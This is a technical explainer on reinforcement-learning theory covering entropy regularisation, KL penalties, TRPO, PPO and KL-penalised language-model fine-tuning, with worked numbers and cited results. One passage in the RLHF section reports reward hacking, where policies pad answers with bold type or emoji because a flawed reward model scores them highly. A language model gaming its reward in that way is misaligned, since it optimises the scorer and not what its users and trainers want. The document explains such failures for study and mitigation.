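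Suppose that the probability of action 3 is close to zero and the policy is about (0.002, 0.998, 0). Each update now raises action 1's score relative to action 2's by only 0.00016, and action 1's probability takes around 3,100 updates to double to 0.004. The next doubling takes about half as long, and the two actions become equally likely after roughly 6,400 updates. A plot of reward against time would show a long plateau, which someone could easily mistake for the end of training, and then a fairly sudden rise.

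An entropy bonus pushes the policy harder towards actions it rarely takes. It replaces the reward r(a) in the gradient with r(a) − τ log π(a), and the second term grows as an action becomes rarer. In the same position with τ = 0.1, this term adds 0.62 to the reward of action 1 and almost nothing to that of action 2. The difference between the two rewards is then 0.72 instead of 0.1, and the probability of action 1 first doubles after about 450 updates instead of 3,100. A very rare action still recovers slowly, though, because the gradient contains the factor π(a).

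### From 1/t to exp(−Ct)

Mei and colleagues proved general results of this kind for problems with finitely many states and actions. They assume that the algorithm knows the exact gradient and that training has a positive probability of starting in each state. Without the second assumption, training can fail. For example, in a set of separate one-step problems, an agent that never starts in one of them gets no gradient for it and never improves on it. Under these assumptions, the agent avoids the difficulty of the 20-step chain, where it has to find the reward before it can learn from it.

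Without a bonus, the policy's average reward after t updates falls short of the best possible by at most a constant divided by t. In a one-step problem, this shortfall is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of the best action during training. If training starts from the uniform policy over K actions, c is never below 1/K, so the shortfall is at most 5K²/t.

No better analysis could replace 1/t with something faster. Let Δ be the difference in reward between the best action and the second best. Mei and colleagues proved that, for any learning rate up to 1 and large enough t, the error is at least

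Δ²/(6t)

Both bounds are proportional to 1/t, but for the three-action problem with a uniform start, the upper bound of 45/t is 27,000 times the lower bound of 1/(600t). The theorems therefore establish the rate at which the error falls in the long run, but are little help in estimating how many updates a particular problem needs.

With a bonus of fixed weight, the error after t updates falls as exp(−Ct) for some positive constant C. This is called linear convergence because the logarithm of the error falls in a straight line. Each tenfold reduction in the error takes the same number of extra updates, whereas at a rate of 1/t it multiplies the total number of updates by ten.

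### Why the bonus changes the rate

The proofs use an inequality that takes its name from the mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz. It guarantees a minimum steepness: wherever the policy still has some error, the objective has a slope of at least a certain size. The objective need not be a simple hill, but gradient ascent cannot come to rest below the top. For a one-step problem without a bonus, the inequality is

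size of gradient ≥ π(a*) · error

where a* is the best action. The factor π(a*) allows for plateaus. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards (5, 4, 4) and the policy (2ε, 1/2 − 2ε, 1/2), where ε is a small number. The policy almost never takes the best action, so its error is close to 1, the largest possible, yet the size of the gradient is at most 3ε. At ε = 0.001 the slope is no more than 0.003.

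To get from steepness to speed, they show that each update at a learning rate of 0.4 raises the average reward by at least a fifth of the squared gradient. Writing δ for the error, this gives

δ(t+1) ≤ δ(t) − (c²/5) · δ(t)²

An error of 0.1 shrinks by an amount proportional to 0.01, and an error of 0.01 by an amount proportional to 0.0001. Progress slows as the policy improves, and the resulting bound is 5/(c²t).

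With the bonus, the error in the inequality appears under a square root:

size of gradient ≥ C(π) · √error

The square root of a small error is much larger than the error. For example, it is 0.01 for an error of 0.0001. The squared gradient is now proportional to the error, so each update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

The factor C(π) depends on the lowest probability that the policy gives to any action, so the argument needs that probability to stay above some positive floor. The bonus ensures this. The regularised optimum gives every action a positive probability, and Mei and colleagues proved that the probabilities also stay away from zero as the policy approaches that optimum. Without a bonus, no such floor exists, because the best policy gives the worse actions zero probability.

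For one-step problems they also have a more direct argument. The target distribution has scores r(a)/τ, apart from a constant that shifts all of them equally. If η is the learning rate, each update multiplies the distance between the current scores and these target scores by at most

1 − τη · min π(a)

where min π(a) is the lowest action probability. An update that always shrinks the distance to its destination by some fraction is a contraction, and the floor ensures that the fraction never dwindles to nothing.

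But the floor can be very low. In the three-action problem with τ = 0.1, the target gives action 3 a probability of 0.00009. Close to the target, the distance is then guaranteed to halve only about every 190,000 updates. With τ = 1, the lowest probability is 0.176, and the distance halves at least every ten updates. The stronger bonus therefore has a much faster guaranteed rate, but its target policy earns 0.803, compared with 0.973 for the weaker bonus. Actual training may be much faster than either guarantee.

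### Very slow problems

In problems with many steps, the constants can be far worse. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, set out a result that Li and colleagues first published in 2021. For any γ above 0.96 and a large enough number of states |S|, there is a problem in which the plain softmax policy gradient needs at least

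(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring its error down to 0.15 in every state. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on the problem. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1−γ). If the horizon grows by 1/c₂ steps, the exponent doubles, and the number of updates is roughly squared.

This is compatible with the 1/t bound, because the bound's constant depends on how rare the best action becomes. An action that is best in the long run can look poor while the policy still behaves badly in later states, and every update during that time makes the action rarer. By the time the policy has improved there, the action may have almost no probability left.

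It is less clear whether an entropy bonus rules out such cases. The constant C in the exponential rate that Mei and colleagues proved for problems with many steps contains the square of the lowest action probability during training. The proof shows only that this probability is positive, and Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* that it might be exponentially small in the number of states or the horizon. C would then be exponentially small too, and convergence could still take impractically long.

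A harsher penalty does have an explicit guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues, whose work Cen and Chi also survey, added the average of log π(a|s) over all states and actions to the objective, which is a forward KL penalty toward the uniform policy, up to a constant. This penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, whereas entropy changes very little when a rare action becomes rarer. With a suitable weight, convergence is slow but not exponentially so, since the number of updates needed for an error of ε grows with 1/ε² and with the squares of the numbers of states and actions. Cen and Chi note that practitioners use this penalty less than the entropy bonus.

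### The natural policy gradient

Another way to deal with the plateau is to change the optimiser. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far it changes the policy's probabilities and not by how far it changes the scores. When a policy is nearly deterministic, even a large change in the score of a rare action barely alters the probabilities, so this method allows a large change. With a separate score for each action, the correction exactly cancels the factor π(a) in the gradient. Without a bonus, the update becomes

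π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(η Q(s,a)/(1−γ))

In the three-action problem, γ is zero, so Q is the reward. At a learning rate of 0.4, each update raises the ratio of action 1's probability to action 2's by about 4%. From the bad start, where action 2 is five times as likely, action 1 overtakes it after about 40 updates. The comparison with 7,000 is loose because the same learning rate has a different effect in the two methods, but the plateau disappears without an entropy bonus.

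Cen and colleagues analysed the natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus, for which the update is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s)^(1−ητ/(1−γ)) · exp(η Q_τ(s,a)/(1−γ))

Here Q_τ is the action value including future entropy. The power, which lies between 0 and 1, flattens the old policy slightly before the exponential reweights it. In a one-step problem, taking logarithms gives

log π_new(a) = (1 − ητ) log π_old(a) + ητ · r(a)/τ + constant

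The target distribution's log-probabilities are r(a)/τ plus a constant. Each update therefore sets the policy's log-probabilities to a weighted average of their current and target values, up to a constant, which multiplies the remaining difference by 1 − ητ. At η = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, the difference halves about every 17 updates, regardless of how rare action 3 is. At η = 1/τ, the policy reaches the target in one update.

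For problems with many steps, Cen and colleagues proved that any learning rate up to (1−γ)/τ brings the error in the regularised values below ε within about

(1/ητ) · log(1/ε)

updates, leaving out constants inside the logarithm. The numbers of states and actions hardly matter. The researchers also ran both methods on the three-action problem. The natural gradient took a more direct path to the regularised optimum than the plain gradient, and both converged faster at τ = 1 than at τ = 0.1.

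In the formula, a larger τ means faster convergence only when the learning rate is fixed. At the largest permitted learning rate, (1−γ)/τ, the update raises the old policy to the power zero, so that term drops out. The new policy is then the Boltzmann distribution over the current action values, and the algorithm is called soft policy iteration. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, whatever the value of τ. Ordinary policy iteration, which switches to the action with the highest current value in each state, has a guarantee of the same order without an entropy bonus.

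Near the regularised optimum, soft policy iteration becomes faster still. Once all the policy's log-probabilities are within 1 of their final values and the error is small enough, each round roughly squares the scaled error, so 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001. This quadratic convergence reduces the number of further rounds to about log log(1/ε). The theorem requires the optimal regularised policy to keep visiting every state in the long run.

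All of this assumes exact action values, which a real agent has to estimate. Cen and colleagues show that if no estimate is off by more than δ, the error falls at the same rate until it reaches a floor proportional to δ. At the largest learning rate, the floor for the action values is at most 2γδ/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.9, this bound is 180δ, and smaller learning rates give a higher bound. Their estimate of the total number of samples needed grows with the eighth power of the horizon, compared with the third power for the best possible method. They call this estimate extremely crude, and reusing samples between updates may lower it. Still, when sampling error dominates, an exponential rate in the number of updates gives little practical advantage.

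### What the fast rate converges to

With an entropy bonus, all the exponential rates are for convergence to the regularised optimal policy. In the three-action problem at τ = 0.1, this policy takes the second-best action 27% of the time, and further training does not change that. The regularisation bias is the reward this policy loses compared with the policy that is best without the bonus.

A short argument limits the bias. The entropy in a single state is at most log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, so the discounted total over an episode is at most log|A|/(1−γ). The regularised optimum scores at least as well as the truly best policy on reward plus τ times entropy. It can therefore lose no more reward than it gains from the entropy term, and the bias is at most

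τ log|A| / (1−γ)

Cen and colleagues use this bound to calculate how many updates it takes to come within ε of the best true reward. They set τ to (1−γ)ε/(4 log|A|), which makes both the bias and the leftover entropy term small enough. But the number of updates is proportional to 1/(ητ), so a smaller τ makes training slower. At a fixed learning rate, the total is of order (1/ε) · log(1/ε), and the exponential speed-up is lost unless the learning rate rises as τ falls. Cen and Chi note that the natural gradient also converges exponentially without a bonus if the learning rate is increased or adapted.

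The linear bound is too pessimistic for small temperatures. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the bias shrinks roughly as

exp(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is now the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best action in its state. They also proved a lower bound that matches this up to a power of 1/τ, so the exponent is right. The three-action problem, where Δ is 0.1, shows how much difference this makes:

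| Temperature τ | Linear bound on the bias | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.027 |
| 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.00067 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.0000045 |

The bias is negligible when τ is well below Δ. In practice, nobody knows Δ before solving the problem, and a bonus that is harmless in one state may be too strong in another where the actions are closer in value.

Müller and Cayci's proof also shows that lowering the temperature is closely related to training for longer. If the natural policy gradient starts from the uniform policy and runs without a bonus, in the limit of very small steps, its policy at time t is exactly the regularised optimum for τ = 1/t. In a one-step problem, for example, the scores grow in proportion to time, so the policy at time t is proportional to exp(t · r(a)), which is the Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1/t. A fixed entropy bonus therefore makes training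 settle at a policy that training without a bonus would pass through on its way to the best one. If several policies are tied for best, training without a bonus ends at the one closest to the starting policy, so a uniform start leads to the one with the highest entropy.

Judged by true reward, the unregularised natural gradient is also faster in the long run. Müller and Cayci show that its error after k updates falls roughly as exp(−Δηk), again with a matching lower bound. For the version with a bonus, they choose the temperature that best balances bias against speed for a given k, which is √(2Δ/(ηk)), and the guarantee is roughly

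exp(−√(Δηk/2))

This is a large improvement on the earlier guarantee of log(k)/(ηk), but it is still slower than training without a bonus. When Δηk is 200, the expressions give exp(−200) without a bonus and exp(−10), or 0.00005, with one. Part of the difference may come from the analysis, since the second expression is only an upper bound. But at any fixed temperature the bias never goes away, so the unregularised method must eventually do better.

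In a one-step problem with a uniform initial policy, an entropy bonus only slows and limits the policy's shift towards high-reward actions. After k updates without a bonus, the policy is proportional to exp(ηk · r(a)). With a bonus, the multiplier of r(a) is (1 − (1−ητ)^k)/τ, which is below ηk from the second update onwards and never exceeds 1/τ.

From a bad start, the bonus helps for a while because it also reduces the influence of the initial policy. With η = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, action 1 becomes more likely than action 2 after about 24 updates, instead of 40 without the bonus. By about the 60th update, however, the unregularised policy favours action 1 more strongly. With the bonus, action 1 can never become more than 2.7 times as likely as action 2.

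These results are consistent with the 1/T bound that Cen and Chi give for the unregularised natural gradient after T updates, which they say cannot be improved in general. The exponential rate applies to one fixed problem, while the 1/T bound covers all problems at once. For any number of updates T, there is a problem whose Δ is about 1/(ηT), where the exponential decay has barely begun and the error is still of order 1/(ηT). Such a problem is hard because its best actions are almost tied, but this also means that choosing the wrong one loses little reward. The exponential bound on the bias doesn't help there either, because τ would have to be well below an already tiny Δ.

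### Turning the bonus down

A fixed bonus helps most at the start of training and does harm at the end, so an obvious idea is to reduce it along the way. Mei and colleagues studied two ways of doing this with the plain policy gradient in one-step problems. The simpler one uses the bonus until the best action is the most likely one, as it always is in the target distribution, and then switches the bonus off. From then on the best action has a probability of at least 1/K, so there is no plateau, and the error after t₂ further updates is at most 5K²/t₂.

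This gives any starting policy the same guarantee as a uniform start, but the final rate is 1/t again. The first stage can also be long, because the bound on its length grows as exp(1/τ), a factor of about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. The right time to switch depends on Δ, which is unknown. Mei and colleagues suggest switching when the policy has almost stopped changing. With exact gradients, one could skip the first stage by resetting the policy to uniform, but they note that a uniform start isn't enough when the gradients are noisy.

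The other way is to lower the temperature gradually, for example as τ = αΔ/log t with a positive constant α. The bias exp(−Δ/τ) then equals t^(−1/α), so it falls faster than 1/t if α is below 1. It is harder to show that the policy keeps up with the moving target. As the target approaches the best policy, the probabilities of the other actions go to zero, so they no longer have the positive lower bound that made the update a contraction. Mei and colleagues could prove only a bound that depends on how fast the lowest probability shrinks. They conjecture that in some cases the error falls as log(t)/t^(1/α), and their simulations agree with this. They left open the theory for problems with many states.

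Researchers have obtained stronger results with the natural gradient. Müller and Cayci describe a scheme by Li, Lan and Zhao that lowers the temperature exponentially while raising the learning rate, and reduces the true error in proportion to γ^k. The policy also converges to the optimal policy with the highest entropy. But similar methods achieve the same rate with no bonus, and Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini showed that this rate is the best possible for that family of methods. For these exact methods, annealing removes the harm done by a fixed bonus, but the speed comes from the increasing learning rate.

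### Beyond a separate score for each action

Real policies do not have a separate score for each action in each state. When the states or actions are continuous, this is impossible, and the proof by Mei and colleagues no longer works because changing one parameter affects many actions at once. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, extend the exponential rate to policies of the form

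π(a|s) ∝ μ(a) · exp(θ · g(s,a))

where g(s,a) is a fixed list of numerical features, θ is the list of parameters, and μ is a reference distribution over actions. The regulariser is a KL penalty toward μ, and becomes an entropy bonus if μ is uniform. Their theorem concerns the plain gradient in the limit of very small steps, with exact values.

One assumption is that the features can represent the regularised action values of every policy exactly, apart from a term that depends only on the state. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this will not always hold in practice. The other assumption, which replaces the floor on probabilities, is that whichever direction the parameters move in, the actions that gain most have zero probability in total under μ. Those actions could be a single point in a continuous range, for instance, but not an interval. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption,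 the KL penalty grows without limit whenever the parameters do. Following the gradient never makes the objective worse, so the parameters must stay bounded and the policy can never come too close to being deterministic.

Trigonometric and certain polynomial features pass this test, but a standard set of triangular "hat" functions on the interval from 0 to 1 does not. With four of these functions, some parameter choices make all actions in the middle third of the interval tie for the highest score. As these parameters grow, the policy approaches a uniform distribution over that third. Its KL divergence from the uniform policy over the whole interval levels off at log 3, or 1.10 nats, so the penalty no longer keeps the parameters from growing. The proof therefore fails for these features, but this doesn't show that training would fail.

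The natural policy gradient requires weaker assumptions about the features. Chen and colleagues point out that, when the values are exact, it keeps the log-probabilities bounded by itself for almost any features that do not duplicate one another. Cayci and colleagues had already proved that it converges at an exponential rate with an entropy bonus and policies of this form. Neither result covers the policies that most practitioners use, because neural networks learn their features during training.

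## What does a KL penalty toward the previous policy do?

A KL penalty toward the previous policy makes each update smaller. Its anchor moves with training, so the penalty doesn't change which policy is best in the end. An entropy bonus does shift the optimum, because it always pulls toward the uniform policy. The KL penalty also makes the policy depend on all past value estimates, not only the latest, which lets random errors cancel. TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms, limit each update in a similar way, though PPO does so quite loosely.

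### The sum of past estimates

Let π_k be the policy after k updates, and let Q_k(a) be the current estimate of each action's value in some state. The next policy maximises

E[Q_k(a)] − β KL(π‖π_k)

This is the one-step objective with a KL penalty, where Q_k is the reward and π_k is the reference. Its target distribution is therefore

π_{k+1}(a) ∝ π_k(a) · exp(Q_k(a)/β)

The natural policy gradient without a bonus makes the same update, with β equal to (1−γ)/η. Cen and Chi note that this update is also that of multiplicative weights, a method for making repeated decisions. Both are cases of mirror descent, in which each step improves a linear approximation of the objective minus a divergence from the current point.

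The old policy π_k came from the same formula, so we can substitute for it, and then for π_{k−1}, all the way back to the start. If training starts from the uniform policy,

π_{k+1}(a) ∝ exp( (Q_0(a) + Q_1(a) + … + Q_k(a)) / β )

This is a Boltzmann distribution over the average estimate, with temperature β/(k+1). The temperature falls toward zero with each update, so with exact values the policy converges to the best action. The weight β affects only how many updates this takes.

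The three-action problem with rewards (1.0, 0.9, 0.1) shows the difference from a fixed anchor. With β = 1 and the bad starting policy, the updates give:

| Updates | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Entropy (nats) | KL from the starting policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.940 | 0.254 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.874 | 0.439 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.645 | 0.004 | 0.673 | 2.88 |
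| 50 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.144 | 4.41 |
| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 4.60 |

With a penalty of the same weight toward the starting policy, the optimum is the policy in the second row, and further training would never move the policy beyond it.

### Why errors cancel

Real agents have to estimate Q. Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, and each new estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. An agent that uses only its latest estimates ranks the worse action higher 44% of the time. If it sums 100 estimates of each action, this falls to 8%, and with 1,000 it almost never happens.

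Vieillard and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, turned this into a guarantee for value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each action from the estimated values of the states that follow. Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, restate the bound. After k updates, the policy's values fall short of the best possible by at most

(2/(1−γ)) · (1/k) · ( ‖ε_1 + … + ε_k‖ + 2q_max + βγ log|A| )

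Here ε_j is the error in the j-th estimate, ‖·‖ means the largest absolute value over all states and actions, and q_max is the largest value estimate. The errors are added before their size is measured, so positive and negative errors offset each other. The usual analysis without a KL penalty adds the sizes of the errors instead, so they cannot offset each other.

The bound is also proportional to the horizon 1/(1−γ), whereas the standard guarantee for value iteration with errors is proportional to its square. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 instead of 10,000. The other two terms arise because the penalty slows changes to the policy. They shrink only as 1/k, and the last one grows with β.

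Averaging does not reduce an error that is the same every time, and it works poorly against rare, large errors. Kitamura and colleagues tested the method on random 5 × 5 mazes, adding an error between 0 and 100 only at every hundredth update. The policy kept oscillating with a small KL weight, while a large weight let it reach the optimum but much more slowly. Their remedy raises the weight when the errors are large and then lets it decay. A real agent cannot observe its errors directly, so they approximate them with the gap between each estimate and its training target.

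The bound also assumes that the agent can compute each new policy exactly. With neural networks, this would require storing every past value function, so practical versions approximate their sum, which introduces errors that the theorem does not cover.

### Adding an entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus of weight τ as well, old estimates fade. Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, show that the policy becomes

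π_{k+1}(a) ∝ exp( (Q_k(a) + αQ_{k−1}(a) + α²Q_{k−2}(a) + …) / (β+τ) )

where α = β/(β+τ). If the estimates settle at a fixed Q, the whole expression settles at exp(Q/τ), which is the optimum for the entropy bonus alone. The KL penalty again leaves the destination unchanged, and all of the bias comes from the entropy term.

The fading also limits how far errors can cancel. With β = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, α is 0.9 and the policy in effect depends on about the last ten updates. In the example with two noisy actions, the weighted sum favours the worse action about 27% of the time, however long training continues. *StaQ* (2025), which studies versions of mirror descent with a limited memory of past estimates, likewise finds that value iteration with an entropy bonus can retain some error permanently.

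In return, the influence of the starting point disappears faster, as α^k instead of 1/k. Kozuno and colleagues use this to bound the number of queries needed by an agent that can query a simulator about any state and action. They let both weights go to zero while keeping their ratio fixed, which preserves the averaging but removes the entropy bias. For a small enough target error, the number of queries grows with the cube of the horizon, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better. KL alone also achieves the cube, but the guarantee covers a narrower range of target errors. At a horizon of 100, the target error must be below 0.0001, compared with 0.01 with both terms.

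### TRPO: a hard limit

Another reason for policy-gradient methods to stay near the previous policy is that it collected their data. Reweighting the recorded actions accounts for how a new policy would choose in the same states, but not for the different states it would visit. The reweighted estimate of the new policy's performance, called the surrogate objective, is therefore reliable only for policies close to the previous one. The trust region is the set of policies for which an algorithm relies on this estimate.

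Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the theorem behind this idea, which goes back to work in 2015. The true improvement is at least

surrogate gain − (2ξγ/(1−γ)²) · D²

where ξ is the largest absolute advantage and D is the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, or simply the amount of probability that moves. An agent that maximises this lower bound at every update can never get worse.

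The guarantee is too strict to follow literally. The surrogate gain is at most 2ξD/(1−γ), so the bound can be positive only if D is below (1−γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99, this limits an update to moving about 1% of the probability in any state.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) replaces the penalty with a limit, maximising the surrogate subject to an average KL divergence of at most δ. If δ is 0.01 nats, for example, the total variation between the old and new policies is at most 7% in a state whose divergence equals δ. TRPO uses the forward KL, KL(π_old‖π_new), although the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal for small steps.

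According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, TRPO approximates the surrogate with a linear function and the KL divergence with a quadratic, which makes the natural policy gradient the best direction. It takes the longest step that keeps the approximate divergence within a limit δ, then checks the actual divergence and shortens the step if it exceeds δ. This check is the main practical difference from the plain natural gradient, whose fixed learning rate does not guarantee any particular limit on the divergence. Because of the approximations, TRPO is not guaranteed to improve the policy at every update. It usually does, according to *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), and the worst possible drop in performance from a step depends on δ.

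### PPO: clipping the ratio

TRPO needs information about second derivatives, which is expensive for large networks. PPO, from 2017, uses ordinary gradients and the ratio w = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s) for each action in the data. For each one it maximises

min( w·A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where A is the estimated advantage and clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take ε = 0.2. If an action was better than average and its probability has already risen by more than 20%, the expression is constant and its gradient is zero. The same happens once a worse-than-average action has lost more than 20% of its probability. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains, so training can correct the mistake.

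Clipping removes the gradient that would push the probability ratio further out of the clipping range, but it does not keep the ratio inside. Right after the agent collects new data, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so a large first step can overshoot the range. The clipped term then has zero gradient and cannot pull the ratio back, while updates for other actions can push it further out because all actions share the network's parameters. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) therefore favours a smooth penalty, whose gradient outside the allowed region pushes the policy back.

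### Measuring updates to a language model

PPO and its variant GRPO, which computes advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt, are standard for training language models. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio w, a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, is a poor measure of policy change when there are tens of thousands of possible tokens. The total variation between the two policies is half the average of |w − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy, so PPO in effect estimates total variation from a single sample.

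If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, far outside PPO's clipping range, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the range, although 19% of the probability has moved. Clipping especially slows the growth of rare tokens. If each round of data raises a token's probability by at most 20%, going from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes at least 47 rounds. Large drops in the probability of near-certain tokens may be uncommon, though. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) plots the ratios and finds that they stay close to 1 for tokens the old policy was nearly certain of.

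Qi and colleagues' algorithm, DPPO, uses an estimate of the divergence itself to decide when to stop an update. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so DPPO either treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single category or uses only the most likely tokens. On a competition mathematics test, a 30-billion-parameter model learned faster and more stably with DPPO than with GRPO.

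Their theory supports the choice less firmly than their experiments do. For a response of T tokens and rewards of at most 1 in size, one of their bounds subtracts a penalty of 2T(T−1)D² from the surrogate gain. At 1,000 tokens, that penalty exceeds 1 once D passes 0.07%. The other bound can limit a loss but never guarantee a gain, because it subtracts four times the total variation summed along the response, and the surrogate gain is at most twice that sum.

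A different comparison comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*. They kept everything but the clipping rule the same and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters three times under each rule. Their preferred rule requires

w − 1 − log w ≤ δ

which estimates the KL divergence from one token. At δ = 0.07 it allows ratios from 0.671 to 1.422, so a token can gain more than it can lose. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 23.4%, against 19.8% for ordinary clipping at ε = 0.2. But ordinary clipping reached 22.6% once they had tried five values of ε, and with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.6 points over three runs, that gap could be chance. Of the five KL-based rules they tried, the exact KL divergence did worst, at 19.1%. They tested it only at δ = 0.07, and the same number is not equally strict for every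 measure, so this is weak evidence against it.

The choice of divergence should matter little for small updates. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that several common divergences become proportional to the variance of w as the policies approach each other. The disagreements concern large changes and estimates from single tokens. Two other papers question different parts of the rule. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against using one limit for every position in a response. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes that DPPO measures more accurately how far the policy has moved, but still uses the sampled token's ratio to judge whether an update would move it further.

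### Choosing the limit

A KL limit that is too tight wastes data, because the policy barely changes before the agent has to collect more. A limit that is too loose lets an update move the policy to where the surrogate objective is wrong. The damage can be hard to undo because the agent collects its next data with the damaged policy. *Boosting Trust Region Policy Optimization by Normalizing Flows Policy* (2018) says the purpose of the trust region is to avoid such irreversible steps. In Wu and colleagues' model, accuracy rose as the limit δ increased from 0.05 to 0.07, then dropped sharply at higher values, which they attribute to instability or collapse of the policy.

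Limiting the size of each update does not prevent a gradual collapse, however tight the limit. In the table above, every update changes the policy by less than 0.1 nats, yet entropy ends at 0.002. Raising β to 10 reduces every change to less than 0.001 nats, but after 1,000 updates the policy is exactly the same as the final policy in the table.

In that example the policy settles on the best action, but noise can also make it favour one of several equally good actions. Suppose two actions are equally good and each estimate again has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average error shrinks with more updates, but the policy depends on the sum of the errors, which tends to grow. After 100 updates at β = 1, one action is more than 100 times as likely as the other in about half of all runs. The KL penalty doesn't correct this drift, because it keeps the policy close to the previous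 one, which has already drifted.

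## What does a KL penalty toward a fixed starting model do?

A KL penalty toward a fixed starting model changes where training ends up, unlike a penalty toward the previous policy. The trained model balances earning reward against staying close to the starting model's behaviour. The penalty helps keep text fluent and discourages the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward. It also makes it hard to learn anything the starting model rarely did, and some developers of reasoning models and agents have dropped it.

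### Why language-model training adopted the penalty

Language models trained on reward alone have often produced repetitive, less fluent text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley list cases from translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, which preserves fluency that the reward doesn't measure. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it for this reason when they trained models for style.

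Learning from human feedback adds a second reason for the penalty, because the reward comes from a model that makes mistakes. The people who rate responses see only a tiny fraction of what a language model could write. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention policies that fill their answers with bold type or emoji because the reward model scores them highly. If the starting model rarely writes that way, a policy that often does so incurs a large penalty, though a small KL divergence does not rule out every such trick.

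The third reason is forgetting. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the "alignment tax", a loss of abilities that the model had before training on human feedback. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* reports a study by Shenfeld and colleagues that measured the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot. This result suggests that keeping the divergence small protects old skills, but it does not show that a penalty is the best way to do so.

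### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule updates beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the strength of the evidence for it, then rescaling so that the results add up to one. The target distribution of the KL-penalised objective has the same form:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Korbak and colleagues therefore interpret the reference as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. In the three-action example, the reference makes action 2 five times as likely as action 1. At β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of action 1 over action 2 by e, or 2.72. The posterior odds are 2.72 to 5, which match the probabilities of 0.351 and 0.645 in the earlier table. Halving β squares this factor, so a smaller β makes the same reward gap count as stronger evidence.

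Plain reward maximisation has no such posterior. If one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives that response every time. If several tie, a policy that uses only one of them is still optimal. Korbak and colleagues stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would change this. A model that had tried every possible poem and scored each one correctly would still do best by always writing the same poem. They concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one. But they argue that even then, a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that combine several samples often beat the single most likely output.

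The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. Suppose a chatbot must never swear. The target could give zero probability to every response that contains a swear word and keep the others in their original proportions. If 2% of the original responses contain one, each remaining response becomes about 2% more likely. A developer could train a model towards this target, or sample from the original model and discard any response that contains a swear word.

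Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. They also suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models, because without the KL term it leads to degenerate text. That claim looks too strong now that developers train useful reasoning models without the penalty. The argument about the optimum still holds, but training can stop long before reaching it. In the table for the moving reference, ten updates at β = 1 gave exactly the optimum for a fixed reference at β = 0.1. Stopping early can therefore have much the same effect as a penalty.

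### How the reference limits exploration

Training usually starts from a copy of the reference model, so the model first learns from responses drawn from the reference's distribution. The penalty then keeps later responses close to that distribution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target can raise or lower the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(1/β). *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, discussed below, relies on a bound of this kind.

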